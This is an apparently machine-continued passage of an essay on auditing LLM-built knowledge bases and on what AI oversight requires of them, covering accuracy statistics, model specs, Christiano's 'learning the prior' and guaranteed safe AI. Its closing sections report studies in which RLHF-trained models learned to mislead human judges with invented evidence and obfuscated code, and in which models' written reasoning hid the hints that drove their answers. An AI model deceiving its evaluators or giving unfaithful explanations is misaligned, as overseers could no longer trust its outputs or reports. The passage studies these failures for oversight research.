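*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) shows how automatic checking can fail. Only 36 of 76 model-written facts (47.4%) matched Wikidata exactly. Another 26 seemed to contradict it, but manual inspection showed that 24 of these were matching errors, in which the software had failed to identify the right entity. Counting those 24 as correct gives 60 out of 62, or 96.8%. This figure leaves out 14 facts that the software couldn't check, mostly because Wikidata had no corresponding statement.

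Saeed and Razniewski (2026) found a similar gap to MMLU in *LLMpedia*, for which they had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They drew 1,000 at random and found Wikipedia articles on 567 of the subjects. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each generated article and compared them with Wikipedia. It judged that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't settle the other 30.5%.

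If these verdicts are right, the share of true claims could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Saeed and Razniewski describe the unsettled claims as knowledge that the evaluation couldn't reach. Their later paper on the project's website, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), is more careful and says that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination. The later view is better supported. Excluding the unsettled claims would raise the headline figure from 68.4% to 97.1%, so readers need to know which figure a project reports.

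The same audit shows why strata need weights. Support fell from 94.0% for articles one step from the seed to 56.0% for those six steps away. A simple average of the six layers is 76%, well above the 68.4% in the random sample, presumably because most articles are in the deeper layers. Equal weights would bias the estimate less for GPTKB v1.5, where accuracy hardly changed with depth.

### The audit of GPTKB 2.0

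Hu and colleagues audited GPTKB 2.0 twice with the same four labels. "Plausible" meant that a triple was consistent with web sources but had no direct support there, and "implausible" meant that it was inconsistent with them. One of the researchers judged 200 triples, and a model that could search the web judged 1,000. Here are their results beside those for GPTKB v1.5:

| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0, human judge | GPTKB 2.0, model judge |
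|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the triples | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Sample | 100 per layer | 200 at random | 1,000 at random |
| True | 75% | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 5.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Implausible | (not used) | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| False | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

A second researcher judged 100 of the 200 triples and gave 90 of them the same label as the first judge. The second judge called 90% true and 1% false. If the first judge called about 94.5% of these triples true, the two would agree on about 85 by chance, which makes kappa only about 0.3, partly because nearly all the labels are "true". Even so, the two disagreed about far more triples than either called false, so the false rate depends heavily on who is judging. One triple marked false was (The Theory of Wages, mainSubject, unemployment). A more lenient judge might have accepted it, since a book about wages could discuss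 unemployment at length.

The team could verify 96% of a random sample of entities, but only 90.5% of those missing from Wikidata. Another 4.9% of the missing entities were plausible, and 4.6% had no supporting evidence. One without evidence is "God and Fatherland", which the base describes as the official English motto of the Colombian Air Force. Since 36.8% of entities are missing from Wikidata, the two rates imply that about 99% of those in Wikidata are verifiable. So most of the doubtful entities are among those the base adds to what Wikidata already has.

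The accuracy estimates of 75% for the earlier version and 94.5% for GPTKB 2.0 are not directly comparable. The source model changed, and the new pipeline separates things that share a name. The judges also changed, and those for GPTKB 2.0 saw a description of each subject. Without descriptions, three model judges rated only 76% to 84% of GPTKB 2.0's triples true.

One of the additional tests by Hu and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. Llama 4 Scout, using fixed search queries and no descriptions, judged 79.9% of the GPTKB 2.0 triples true and 19.9% false. These figures are close to the 75% and 19.5% that an older Llama model gave GPTKB v1.5. With similar judges, the difference in the share of true triples shrinks from nearly 20 points to about 5. Measuring the improvement properly would require giving the same judges a mix of triples from both bases, without telling them which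 base each came from.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a way to correct a model judge's score. The auditor first has people label a sample of entries and measures two things about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of true entries that it approves, and its specificity is the share of false entries that it rejects. The correction is then:

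```
true share = (approved share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Suppose the judge of GPTKB v1.5 approved 80% of true triples, because the snippets often lacked the evidence, and rejected 95% of false ones. Its 75% approval rate would then mean that (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 93%, of the triples were true. If it instead approved 95% of true triples and rejected 80% of false ones, the corrected figure would be about 73%. These error rates are hypothetical, and Ghosh and colleagues report neither rate for their judge.

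The auditor can't assume that a model judge is too strict, either. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) found that models tended to overestimate the accuracy of DBpedia, a knowledge base that software extracted from Wikipedia.

### How accurate curated bases are

The makers of YAGO, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia and other curated sources, validated its accuracy at above 95%. Companies may want higher accuracy than that. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) mention in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* that Google never put its automatically built Knowledge Vault into production, partly because it fell short of 99% accuracy.

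Wikidata has no comparable overall figure. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) examined signs of low quality across more than a billion statements, including statements that editors had removed or marked as deprecated. These signs help editors find bad statements, but they don't show how many errors remain unnoticed.

A knowledge base can also be much less accurate than the encyclopedia it comes from. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) cites an estimate that about 12% of DBpedia's triples are wrong. In the paper's own sample, about 27% of entities had an incorrect type, even with very broad types. For narrower types, the error rate was 73% for programming languages and below 15% for mayors.

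GPTKB 2.0's 94.5% is close to YAGO's standard. Its 95% interval, from about 90% to 97%, includes that standard but not 99%. By the second researcher's stricter judgment, GPTKB 2.0 would be further from both.

### What a sample of 200 leaves open

The human judge found four false triples in 200, but another random 200 might have contained one or eight. The textbook way to express this uncertainty is the Wald interval, which here puts the error rate between 0.06% and 3.9%. It is unreliable for small samples and rates near zero. If a judge finds no errors, the interval shrinks to exactly zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that this implies certainty just because the sample contained no errors.

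Marchesin and Silvello, in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, recommend the Wilson interval instead. In the notation below, adapted from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), p is the observed rate, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

With p = 0.02 and n = 200, the centre is 2.9% and the half-width is 2.1%, so the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. In a base of 38.4 million triples, that means between 0.3 million and 1.9 million false entries. For low error rates, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends an exact method, which avoids the approximation behind these formulas but tends to give wider intervals. Here it gives 0.5% to 5%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

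If auditors drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often read this as a 95% chance that the true rate is inside the one interval they have, which is not strictly correct. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) recommends a Bayesian interval that does support that reading, although it requires a starting assumption about the rate. If the auditor starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the Bayesian interval for GPTKB 2.0 is also about 0.8% to 5%.

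None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judge. The model judge found 5 false triples in 1,000, for an interval of 0.2% to 1.2%. This is narrower than the human judge's interval, but it doesn't include the 2% that the human judge found. Having the model check a million triples would make its interval tiny without making its labels more accurate. Only more human labels would reduce the uncertainty about the model judge's accuracy.

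Suppose an auditor checks 200 random entries for one dangerous kind of error, such as a wrong maximum dose for a medicine, and finds none. If a share p of the base had this error, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So even after a clean sample of 200, GPTKB 2.0 could still contain about 570,000 dangerous entries. The upper limit on p is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 entries without a single dangerous error, and the base could still contain 38,000 dangerous entries.

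### How errors add up in a conclusion

A program that reasons from the base usually needs several entries to be right at once. For example, it might use three triples to conclude that BMW started in Germany:

```
(BMW, foundingLocation, Munich)
(Munich, locatedIn, Bavaria)
(Bavaria, locatedIn, Germany)
```

If 94.5% of triples are true and errors are independent, three randomly chosen triples are all true with probability 0.945³, or 0.84. At 75% accuracy, the probability is 0.42. If a program drew a million conclusions from three such triples each, about 156,000 would depend on at least one false premise at 94.5% accuracy, and about 578,000 at 75%.

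Errors in a real base aren't fully independent. If the software has merged two people named Eleonora Gonzaga, many triples under that name may be wrong together. This makes little difference at high accuracy, because the chance that all three triples are true is between 0.835 (1 − 3 × 0.055) and 0.945 however the errors are related. At 75% accuracy, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, so the auditor would have to find out how the errors cluster.

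A false premise doesn't always make the conclusion false. If the first triple named Nuremberg instead of Munich, the program would still correctly conclude that BMW started in Germany. But the conclusion would be right by luck, and the program would name the wrong city if asked.

### Why an average can't vouch for a single entry

Veseli and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, an older model, could add missing statements to Wikidata. They kept only its most confident answers and had people check 800 of them across 16 relations. They estimated that it could add 27 million statements, of which 90% would be correct. But accuracy was 100% for *officialLanguage*, 24% for *ownedBy* and 14% for *hasCapital*. The average is high because three relations about languages account for 96% of the statements, so it doesn't show how accurate the other relations are.

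GPTKB 2.0 could contain differences like these, but its audits are too small to show them. It has 207,633 relations, and a sample of 200 triples can include at most 200 of them. An average relation, with 185 triples, has only about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in the sample. The 94.5% figure therefore gives almost no information about *distanceToDresden*.

Targeted checking starts with the entries most likely to be wrong or to do the most harm if they were. A program can search for suspicious patterns, such as a current representative born before 1850. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites a study that looked for Wikidata statements with several values that lacked a required detail. Only 0.24% of statements matched, but that was more than a million to check. In their audit of DBpedia, Marchesin and Silvello instead prioritized the facts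 most useful for later tasks.

The error rate in a targeted check doesn't apply to the rest of the base, since the auditor chose entries that looked suspicious. But she can combine it with a random sample of the others. Suppose a program flags 1% of the base, and 60 of 100 flagged entries turn out to be false, compared with 1 of 100 unflagged ones. The estimated error rate for the whole base is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.6%. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, similarly propose using language models' predictions to sort entries into groups, then sampling those groups to estimate accuracy. A poor model would sort the entries badly and make the estimate less precise, but its predictions wouldn't be used to decide which entries are true.

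For a particular decision, the auditor may not need a sample. If the emergency planner's list depends on 300 distances, she can check all 300 against a road atlas. This would eliminate sampling error, though she could still misread the atlas. She would also have to look for nearby towns that are missing from her list because the knowledge base has no distance for them.

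## Choosing the properties that overseeing an AI system requires

The planner who checks 300 distances against a road atlas should correct every wrong one, because her software acts on them. A researcher who wants to know what GPT-5.1 believes about German towns should leave the same errors alone. Overseeing AI systems involves both kinds of work and several others, so nobody can decide whether a knowledge base is good enough without knowing the job. Here are five common jobs, with the properties that each needs:

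| Job | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what a model believes | Clear meaning, fidelity to the model | Truth, human authorship, causal use |
| Supplying facts that a system acts on | Truth, independent justification, causal use | Human authorship, fidelity to the model that wrote the entries |
| Stating rules or values that a system must follow | Clear meaning, informed approval, an effect on behaviour | Separate storage, human authorship |
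| Reconstructing why a system failed | A record of what the system used, old versions of entries | Truth, approval |
| Proving that a system stays within limits | Compositional semantics, justified assumptions, a proof about the system that actually runs | Human authorship |

### Learning what a model believes

Suppose a newspaper wants to know where GPT-5.1 would mislead its reporters. The model answers 1,000 questions about office-holders and gets 50 wrong. A faithful epistemic twin contains the same 50 errors, so the newspaper can find them in advance. If volunteers then correct those errors, the twin becomes fully accurate about the office-holders, but GPT-5.1 still gets the same 50 questions wrong, and the newspaper can no longer use the twin to predict which ones.

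An auditor can avoid this by storing corrections separately, so that the McKinley triple stays in place with a note that it is false. Having people write the entries would also do harm here, because an entry written by a volunteer is evidence about the volunteer rather than about the model. The model doesn't need to use the twin either. But each entry must mean what the model meant, so a clustering program that swaps one relation for another does a lot of damage.

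A faithful twin can contradict what a model reports about itself. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, it answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones, because China is more heavily documented. GPTKB v1.5 has 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one. The English prompts may have contributed to this imbalance, but the auditor at least has a count to investigate.

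The same audit looked for sensitive information about people and found phone numbers for two, an email address for one, and a stated sexual orientation for 4,594, mostly activists and celebrities whose orientation was relevant to their fame. A false entry about someone's religion could matter as much as a true one here, because the model might repeat either. The low counts for contact details are only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 might withhold a private address when asked for general facts but reveal it in answer to a different question.

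### Supplying facts that a system acts on

Errors must be removed from a knowledge base that supplies a working system. The system must also use the entries, which the edit test can check. If it ignores them, it is still relying on its weights even when the entries are true, and if it uses them, it will reliably follow any that are false.

Suppose 95% of the relevant entries in a knowledge base are true, the system follows the base 80% of the time, and it is right 70% of the time when it relies on its weights instead. It then answers correctly in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 90%, of cases. Correcting every entry would raise this to 94%, while getting the system to follow the base every time, errors included, would raise it to 95%. A developer who spent the whole budget on fact-checking could therefore miss the larger improvement.

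Some oversight plans require more of a knowledge base than ordinary use does. A comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the possibility of restricting a model to acting only on a knowledge base that people can interpret, so that reading the base would reveal every fact that could influence the model. The limited-memory models partly do this, but they still complete many factual statements with the store switched off. Even a complete restriction would cover only the facts and not how a model uses them, since one system could use a map of a chemical plant to plan an evacuation and another could use the same map to plan an attack.

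### Asking people to judge what a model has learned

In *Learning the prior*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way to put readable claims between what a model learns and what it does. He begins with a weakness of ordinary training. Developers fit a network to questions with known answers and then use it on new ones, but how it extends the pattern depends partly on technical details of the training. A thoughtful person who had studied the same data might extend it quite differently.

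Beth Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, her account of the same idea. All the huskies in a set of training photos happen to be standing on snow. A network could learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky". That rule works on every training photo but fails on a husky in a field.

Christiano would have the lessons of the data written out as a text, called Z. For dog photos, Z might state that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. For forecasting, it might contain rules for extending trends and estimates with their uncertainty, such as "each patient infects between two and three others". People judge how plausible Z is on its face, and how likely a given answer would be if Z were true. Models learn to imitate both judgments, and a search looks for the text with the best score:

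```
score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),   summed over the old questions x with answers y
```

People then use the winning text to answer a sample of the new questions, and another model learns to imitate them on the rest.

Suppose people find the fluffy-dog text 1,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel text. If both fit the training photos equally well, the fluffy-dog text is chosen. But if the white-pixel text makes the right label 10% more probable on each of 100 photos, the data favour it by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. That outweighs the factor of 1,000, so the white-pixel text is chosen instead. Human judgment protects the system only when the data don't favour the bad explanation too strongly.

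The proposal assumes that people can understand Z and that the system's answers depend on it. The design does much to ensure the second, because Z is used only to help a person make predictions, as Christiano explains in the discussion below his post. If a network instead answers first and then writes an explanation, its answers may not depend on that explanation. People don't have to write Z themselves, since a search can find it. The old answers and people's sense of what is plausible both support Z.

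The first assumption is harder to satisfy. Christiano considers texts trillions of words long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words without a break. He suggests that a second model could produce any part of the text on demand, while two others debate what the text implies and quote short passages to a human judge. The judge would understand almost none of Z directly, and the result would depend on whether the debaters bring up the passages that matter.

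Barnes thinks the biggest problem with text is that language may be unable to convey some knowledge efficiently. It is hard to describe how to recognise a dog, and much less clear how to explain protein folding. She considers replacing part of the text with a network in which each piece is labelled with what it detects. But someone could label a snow detector "husky detector", and it would do just as well on the training photos. McDermott's complaint about misleading names applies here too. Barnes hopes people would notice that a supposed husky detector ignores ears and fur. She calls the scheme more a research proposal than an algorithm.

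Christiano later became less optimistic about very long texts. He wrote in a comment that if Z has to match everything a network learned, it will probably look a lot like the network's weights, and that the task may just reframe the original problem. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that the final imitator could behave well throughout training and still give a catastrophic answer once in a very large number of questions. Christiano agreed that the method limits only the average error. The proposal therefore looks most promising for knowledge people already put into words, such as forecasting rules, and least promising for skills like vision.

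### Rules and values that developers train into a model

AI companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

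These documents are explicit in form, and people at the companies approved them, but a model may still not behave as they describe. *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and Anthropic commits to reporting departures, for example in the system cards it publishes with its models. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so an auditor of a specialised model has to find out which rules apply.

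The constitution's primary audience is Claude, and Anthropic says it preferred precision to accessibility. By Kirsh's measure, a passage in it could be more explicit for Claude than for a member of the public who wants to object to that passage.

Editing such a document, like editing a knowledge base used for training, doesn't change a model that developers have already trained. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, including a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clearer guidance on false premises. A model that finished training in July might already follow the new rules, or OpenAI could put them into its prompt, but an auditor should still note which version the model was supposed to follow.

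She has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether it follows the rules. If a rule forbids helping someone read a friend's diary without permission, a model might refuse when a user states the plan openly but then help the same user guess the code on the diary's lock. One refusal would show that the model recognises the obvious request, but not that it follows the rule.

OpenAI has its own suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. In an outside study, *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the companies' own documents and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers. Other models judged the answers, so the figure includes some judging errors.

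In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on harder cases, using more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. The models' answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often on requests with high disagreement as on others. Three judge models agreed only moderately on what counted as a violation (kappa 0.42).

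The disagreement among judges matters because the text may cause part of the gap. If a rule to be helpful conflicts with a rule to avoid harm, and no other rule settles which takes priority, a model can't clearly comply with both. More training won't fix an ambiguous rule, and clearer wording won't help if a model ignores a good rule. The models in both experiments are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence that such gaps occur than of how large they are today.

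This job doesn't strictly require separate storage, though it would make rules easier to change. A rule trained into the weights could work well if tests showed that the model followed it. The job does require approval from the people the rules are meant to represent, for the reasons discussed with ValuePrism. A company's approval doesn't show that users, or people the model affects indirectly, agree with the rules.

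### Reconstructing why a system failed

After a failure, an investigator needs to know what information the system used at the time, including anything false. Suppose the emergency planner's software leaves Chemnitz off a warning list because an entry gives its distance from the plant as 175 kilometres instead of 75. An editor corrects the entry the next morning. An investigator who arrives that afternoon finds the correct distance in the knowledge base and no sign of why Chemnitz was left off the list.

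She needs the old version of the entry, a log showing that the software retrieved it, and ideally a way to run the software again. If restoring 175 removes Chemnitz from the list and changing the number back to 75 returns it, she has good evidence of the cause. She needs a derivation record here, even though it does little to establish whether an entry is true. The record has to cover the action as well as the entry, because GPT-5.1 could have written the number without the software using it.

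The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools that would keep such histories for mathematical models and proofs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a store that preserves abandoned attempts as well as successful ones, so that people can inspect where a choice came from. This would help when a failure began with a change nobody thought important.

A model's own account of how it reached an answer is a poor substitute for a log. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, so a reader would usually have seen a fluent explanation that left out something that had changed the answer.

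These models are from early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse, but a model can still produce an explanation without using it. Ordinary software can record retrieved entries, prompts and actions without relying on the model's own account, although such a log doesn't show what happened inside the model. A reliable reconstruction would treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the suspected cause.

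### Proving that a system stays within limits

An investigator examines one failure after it happens, whereas a proof, if it works, rules out a whole class of failures beforehand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components: a world model that describes what the system's actions would cause, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model.

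Suppose a program controls a valve in a chemical plant. The world model relates the valve's position to the pressure in a tank. The specification might require the yearly chance of the pressure exceeding 10 bar to be below one in a million. The verifier has to show that every command the program could issue keeps the risk below that limit. Without a world model, the verifier could prove something about the commands, such as that the valve never opens more than halfway, but nothing about the resulting pressure.

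A bare list of triples couldn't support this proof, because the symbols need exact meanings and the rules for combining them have to cover time, probability and cause. Human authorship is less important. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs for people to audit. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can read is Level 1, causal models that experts have fully audited are Level 3, and models verified as sound simplifications of physics are Level 4.

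Their scale for specifications also measures how definite the meaning is. A natural-language specification interpreted by an unreadable AI system is at Level 2 of 7, and a constitution trained into a model's weights belongs roughly there. Specifications that AI writes and people audit part by part are at Level 5. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels are hard to reach for general-purpose systems. "Never give harmful advice" requires a formal account of harm and a detailed model of the world. "Never give advice you believe is harmful" requires a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs, so this job sometimes depends on the first one.

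Critics mostly question whether the mathematics matches the world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. His example is a proposal to require DNA-synthesis machines to supply proofs that their products are safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does, so nobody could write the necessary world model. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools.

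The second objection is weaker than the first, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to check the system's outputs instead of analysing its weights. In the valve example, a small program could test each command against the limits before the valve moves, whatever kind of network proposed the command. But if the model of the tank omits a blocked pipe, the program will approve dangerous commands even though its proof is valid.

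Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also propose including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven property holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a valve that receives 10,000 commands in a week, an error rate of one in a million per command gives a probability of at least 99% that the property holds all week. An error rate of one in ten thousand lowers that bound to 37%.

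The reply is right that hidden assumptions aren't safer than visible ones, but it doesn't show where a trustworthy ε would come from, especially for people, markets or ecosystems. One suggestion is to require the proof to hold for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. This keeps the model readable, but if the set is wide enough to include everything people might do, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action.

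The requirements must also be translated into formal language, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) identifies this step as a gap in guaranteed safe AI when a model does the translating. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that practical limits like these rule out strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach in its research agenda but describes sound world models as hard to build. It also notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system.

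Recent work has moved towards such narrower targets. ARIA's programme was originally meant to build support for letting powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann reports that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, proposed a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration. Engineers can describe a firewall's inputs and permitted outputs far more completely than they can describe human DNA.

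Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. She adds that anyone who accepts a proof needs reason to think it is about the actual system. For example, a proof about last month's valve program doesn't protect a plant that has since installed a different one.

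### Whether readable output makes people better judges

Most of these jobs rest on the assumption that people judge better when they can read what a system produces. Experimental results on this are mixed and depend largely on what the developers rewarded.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained to earn human approval. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. The training made the models better at convincing people but didn't make them correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

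The models misled people differently on the two tasks. On the passages, they got better at inventing evidence and building consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programs, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The passage result is therefore a reason to be wary of polished text, while the program result partly supports the case for readability.

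Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried to train for readability directly in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In some rounds the team rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small one accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the deceptive ones. When the team had rewarded only correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging the solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

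Later work found the same two-sided effect outside mathematics. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet chat with people who were taking a quiz for money. Compared with people who had no adviser, their accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when the model argued for correct answers and fell by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones, although the conversation was easy to read in both conditions.

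Length can mislead people too, even when nobody intends it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but didn't make the answers more accurate.

Most of these experiments used arguments or worked solutions, which give a reader reasons to agree, unlike a bare triple. The closest evidence for knowledge bases is that judges of GPTKB 2.0 accepted more triples when they could read the descriptions, but acceptance rates can't show whether the descriptions helped the judges decide correctly or merely persuaded them to accept. To find out, Hu and colleagues would need triples already known to be true or false, so they could count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

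### Whether format or checking should come first

One side of the dispute holds that format has to come first, because people can check only what they can read. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found the mistake in the McKinley triple by checking random triples. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 could have kept making it unnoticed until somebody happened to ask about the right district.

But the word "only" is too strong. People test pocket calculators without reading their circuits, and researchers measured how often models break the Model Spec without decoding any weights. Such tests can show that a system usually answers a certain kind of question correctly. They are much worse at revealing errors on subjects nobody thought to ask about, which is where a readable base has its clearest advantage.

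The other side worries that people will trust unchecked entries because they look orderly. The experiments partly support this. Wen and colleagues found that optimising for approval made people accept more wrong answers, and the quiz-takers followed a persuasive model towards both right and wrong answers. A triple with an identifier and its own page could easily look as if an editor had reviewed it. However, these results don't show that readability alone creates false trust. In Kirchner and colleagues' work, training for readability improved people's judgment of honest solutions, and the damage came from a model rewarded for deceiving them.

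Publishing unchecked entries is reasonable for a researcher who only wants to know what GPT-4.1 outputs, and publishing only the true ones would ruin the data. The emergency planner, however, needs correct distances. She can use the readable format to find them, but her software shouldn't act on them until someone has checked them.

A knowledge base that serves both users could label every entry with its status, such as "stated by GPT-5.1, not checked" or "matches the road atlas, checked in September 2026". Software could then refuse to act on unchecked entries while leaving them available to researchers. A simple experiment could test whether people would heed the labels. Two groups would see the same mixture of true and false triples, with the labels visible to only one group. Both groups would have access to an atlas, and the experimenter would count how many false distances each group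 accepts.
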